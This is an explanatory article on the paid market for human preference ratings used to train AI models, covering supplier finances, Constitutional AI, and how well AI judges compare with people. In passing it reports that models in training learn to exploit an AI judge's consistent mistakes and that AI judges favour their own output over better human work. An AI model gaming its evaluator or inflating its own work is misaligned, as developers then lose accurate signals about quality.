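OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. By early 2026, one supplier, Mercor, was paying about 30,000 people, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, cooks and other professionals by the hour to train and test its clients' models.

Almost anyone can say which of two poems is nicer, but as models improved at ordinary requests, developers needed more judgements that few people can make, such as which of two contract clauses would hold up in court. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, the article lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist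 in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. At $400 an hour, if the attorney needs 15 minutes to read two long answers and choose one, the comparison costs $100 before the agency's share.

General labelling is a different market. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers, then hired them back for a similar project at much lower pay. Employers who can do that have no shortage of people with ordinary judgement, but they lack people who can find the mistake in an answer that looks right to everyone else.

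Much of this work now involves tasks other than choosing between answers. Mercor's contractors also write rubrics, or scoring guides, a task Advisor Perspectives compares to designing a bar exam. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has five strict rules, such as a different culture and period for each artefact, and five looser principles, such as engaging language. Writing a rubric takes longer than comparing answers, but a developer can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers.

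Chinese developers have also moved from buying labels to buying tasks, simulated workplaces and automatic checks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). People in the industry quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of work. At those prices, buyers have become stricter. They test whether a supplier's data helps by training models with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

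### The companies in between

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The figure comes from a financial document seen by The Information, as relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from developers of large general models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of it, or about $410 million, to contractors. If contractors earned an average of $100 an hour, which is only a guess, that would pay for some 4 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time for six months.

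Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a growing company earned over the past year. Mercor also claims a network of more than 5 million experts, a figure that counts everyone it could call on, whether or not they are working.

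Its competitors include Handshake, which began by helping students find their first jobs. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said in August that its AI business had gone from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year. Experts receive 60% to 70% of that, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026).

The figures for the two older companies are out of date. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, implying a total value of about $29 billion. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg) describes how Surge AI overtook Scale without outside investors. Surge's 2024 revenue was $1.2 billion, according to a copy of a Forbes post on Gondola. Some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale around the time of the Meta deal, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that part of Mercor's growth came from them.

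| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Handshake's AI business | about $1 billion (chief executive's figure), August 2026 | not given |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, 2024 | $25 billion, 2025 |
| Scale AI | not given | about $29 billion, 2025 |

None of these figures comes from published accounts. They also cover much more than preference ratings, because the same companies sell written answers, rubrics, tests and simulated software. They show that developers spend billions of dollars a year on human expertise, but not how much of that goes to preference ratings.

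### How many comparisons does a model need?

Developers published these numbers more freely a few years ago. OpenAI's simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 choices. For InstructGPT's reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At 2026 prices of $1 to $10 each, those would cost $1.4 million to $14 million, while AI judges could make the same number for less than $14,000.

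Nobody outside the leading companies knows the current numbers, or how these companies divide the work between people and models. According to Lambert, nobody has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Lambert writes that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The developer uses the early batches mainly to refine the instructions, and throws out more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Often it isn't, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on ratings that no final model used.

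Developers can't avoid the rush by stockpiling ratings, because they want comparisons between answers from the current model or a closely related one. Ratings of last year's model mostly concern mistakes that the new one no longer makes. Suppliers also schedule their mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, so even a developer with plenty of money can run short of them when it needs ratings.

### Are the raters still independent of AI?

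A rating adds outside information only if the human rater, not a model, makes the choice. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered one writing task on one platform soon after ChatGPT's release, so the estimate is weak evidence of how specialists compare answers today.

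More recent evidence is anecdotal. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software and that some were caught using AI to rate AI outputs. *AI 数据公司凶猛* mentions reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data. Neither account includes an estimate of how common these practices are.

Raters have an obvious incentive to copy a chatbot's verdicts, since each one earns them a dollar and costs less than a cent to generate. Copying is harder to detect in ratings than in writing because a rating has no wording for a detector to examine. A developer can check how long each rater took, or include pairs of answers on which popular chatbots are known to choose wrongly.

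Raters who copy a chatbot's choices can reverse a result even if they are a minority. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but a popular chatbot always prefers the longer one. If a third of the raters copy the chatbot, the shorter answer gets only 40% of the votes (two-thirds of 60%), and the developer would wrongly conclude that most people prefer the longer one.

### How AI feedback works

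Developers can also openly ask the model to judge answers. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with AI ratings but kept human ratings of helpfulness. Their "constitution" was a list of principles, written by people, describing a good answer.

The first part of the method produces better examples for supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour, and the model suggests playing loud music at four in the morning. The developers show the model its answer with a principle from the list, perhaps one about encouraging harm, and ask it to criticise and revise the answer. The revision might suggest talking to the neighbour or writing to the landlord. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune the model on the last version.

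The second part replaces the human rater, as Lambert explains:

1. The developers take a request and two answers to it, labelled A and B.
2. They show both to a feedback model, along with a principle from the constitution, and ask which answer fits it better.
3. The feedback model's choice becomes the preference rating. With early models, developers compared the probabilities of the next token being "A" or "B". Now they usually let the model reason in writing before it chooses.
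4. They train a reward model on these choices, and the rest of RLHF goes ahead as usual.

People still contribute to this process by writing the principles, and the feedback model learned what words like "harmful" mean from human text. But a few pages of principles replace many thousands of individual human judgments, and the feedback model has to interpret the principles in each case.

Rubrics extend the same idea by giving every request its own criteria. A model often writes these too, sometimes from a reference answer. One set of instructions that Lambert reproduces requires 7 to 20 criteria for each science question. If a person wrote the reference answer, that answer is the only human judgement of the question in the process.

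### Cheap and consistent, but consistently wrong

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise (errors that vary from one rating to the next) and low bias (errors that all point the same way), while AI ratings have low noise and high bias.

Suppose a person picks the better answer 75% of the time, with errors independent of other people's, and an AI judge picks it 90% of the time but repeats its mistakes when shown the same pair again. A majority vote of five people is right about 90% of the time, which matches one AI rating but costs several hundred times as much. A majority of eleven people is right 97% of the time, while asking the AI judge eleven times still gives 90%.

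An AI judge is clearly better value for a developer who wants a decent assistant soon, and Lambert advises newcomers to start with one. The remaining 10% becomes a problem later, because the model learns to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes during training, whereas human raters' mistakes are scattered and mostly cancel out.

Calling human raters "low bias" is too generous, because they share a liking for long, familiar and flattering answers, and averaging the ratings of eleven people doesn't remove it. An AI judge trained on their ratings can pick up these biases and add its own. It is safer to say that people and models have different biases, which is a reason to use both.

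### Which comparisons should people make?

The Allen Institute for AI tested a way to divide the rating work between people and GPT-4. The team built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons, each rated by both GPT-4 and people recruited through Prolific (Miranda, 2024, *Hybrid preferences*). The researchers could therefore use either the human choice or GPT-4's for each comparison.

The researchers built many versions of the dataset, each with a different set of comparisons assigned to people. They trained a reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models give the better answer a higher score. They then fitted a formula that predicts the test score from features of the human-rated comparisons, such as the length of the request and the similarity of the two answers. They could use this formula to search through more versions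 without training a reward model on each one.

The best mixture for MultiPref used human ratings for about 37% of the comparisons, and it scored higher than a dataset rated entirely by people. Miranda reports similar patterns in three other datasets. At $1 per human rating and 1 cent per AI rating, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $3,760 with the MultiPref mixture, instead of $10,000 with human ratings alone.

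In 2024, GPT-4's choice was already at least as useful as a paid worker's for many comparisons. People helped most with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for models. If that is right, the crowd workers' own limits affected the result, and a specialist might have helped most with the most complex requests, where the crowd workers added little.

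The saving leaves out the cost of fitting the formula, which required both kinds of rating. A developer recovers that cost only by applying the formula to new comparisons, and the formula may not work with a new judge. RewardBench tests reward models, so a better score on it doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

### How good are AI judges?

By 2023, AI judges had caught up with human raters on everyday questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Training on AI ratings also worked. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarisation model on AI ratings and another on human ratings. People preferred the AI-rated model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned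 model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human ratings.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without being any wiser, if it can predict what most of them like. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A and 10% prefer B. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (81% both choosing A and 1% both choosing B). A judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time. For an assistant that answers everyday questions, a judge that predicts the popular answer may be all a developer wants.

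AI judges do worse on harder judgements. TASTE, a test published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, has 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. For each pair, a model must choose the proposal that experts favoured. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, that model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 70%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

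A score below chance may be bad luck on 92 pairs, or the model may consistently give higher ratings to something the experts mark down, such as a polished plan for an unimportant experiment. Newer models weren't better judges, although they had improved at most other things. Even experts often disagree about research, as their own 77% shows, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

Models also favor their own work when they act as judges. Lambert cites earlier studies that found this, and recent models still do it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

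A small preference of this kind compounds in a selection loop. Suppose half the candidates are in the judge's own style, the other half are equally good, and the judge scores its own style 0.2 points higher. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of that style by e^0.2, or 1.22. After ten rounds the odds are 7.4 to 1, and 88% of the output is in the judge's style.

Developers have tried to improve AI judges by asking a judge the same question several times, running tournaments between answers, and training separate models specifically for judging. Lambert says these separate models haven't caught on because the leading general models already get extensive training for the task. Asking repeatedly makes a judge's ratings more consistent but doesn't change its preferences. Using a judge from another company would keep a model from favouring its own answers, but the two models may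 have similar preferences if they were trained on similar data.

### Will ratings get dearer, or will developers stop buying them?

Companies that supply human feedback argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as everything else becomes abundant. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claims that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Handshake's Lord argues more specifically that each new model needs harder tasks, because a model learns most from tasks at the limit of its ability, and that limit keeps rising. Both men have a commercial interest in these arguments, but the pay for specialists supports them. So does the behaviour of the leading laboratories, which, Lambert notes, still treat human preference data as an advantage over competitors. Anthropic, which invented Constitutional AI,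 still pays people to choose between outputs.

The opposing argument is that once people have taught a model a task, developers no longer need them for it. This has largely happened with written example answers. Lambert considers models better than most human writers at producing them in bulk, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. When a verifier can check the result, no one has to rate it. The suppliers are preparing for this change. Handshake is developing automatic graders, including one called Gandalf. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on.

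According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors now receive about two-thirds of revenue, but their share would have to fall below half by 2030, when all direct costs together would come to 44%. Mercor also expects developers of large models to supply less than a third of its revenue by then, down from 91%. This suggests that Mercor doesn't expect the laboratories' demand for human ratings to grow without limit, although it has other good reasons to want more customers.

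Both arguments can be right, because one is about the number of comparisons and the other is about spending. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 on 10 million AI comparisons at 1 cent each and $400,000 on 1,000 hours of attorneys' time at $400 an hour. If each attorney makes four comparisons an hour, they make 0.04% of the comparisons and receive 80% of the money.

The evidence so far fits that pattern better than either argument alone. Models are taking over the easy comparisons, and the ones left for people are harder and cost more. Total spending is harder to predict because it depends on whether models improve at expert judgement as fast as they have at expert work. The TASTE results suggest that in at least one field they haven't.

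### One more rating, or any rating at all

The price of a rating reflects the value of one more rating to a developer who already has many. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of users who prefer short answers. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 ratings and 0.5 points with 10,000, after which another 100 ratings hardly reduce it. The developer is then right to pay very little for the next rating, or to have a model guess it.

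The first hundred ratings are worth far more, because without them the developer has no evidence about these users. Similarly, a litre of water costs almost nothing, but nobody can live without water. If AI judges supplied every rating and no one checked them against people, training would aim for whatever the judges rate highly, and nothing inside the training loop could show that this differs from what users want. So a falling price for ordinary ratings doesn't show that developers could do without a human standard.

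Such a standard can be a constitution, a rubric, a set of test questions or a law instead of a set of ratings. A few people can write one for millions of decisions, but an error in it then affects all of those decisions. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems that people had checked. OpenAI stopped using it, and an audit of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛*. Standards also go out of date when models attempt tasks that the people who wrote the standards never considered.

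Checking an AI judge costs much less than replacing it with human raters. If people independently rate a random sample of 400 of its comparisons, a developer can estimate how often the judge agrees with them to within about 4 percentage points. At $1 to $10 per rating, that costs $400 to $4,000, or up to $40,000 if each rating takes an attorney 15 minutes. The developer has to repeat the check for each new model and each new kind of task, using raters who don't rely on a chatbot to choose for them.
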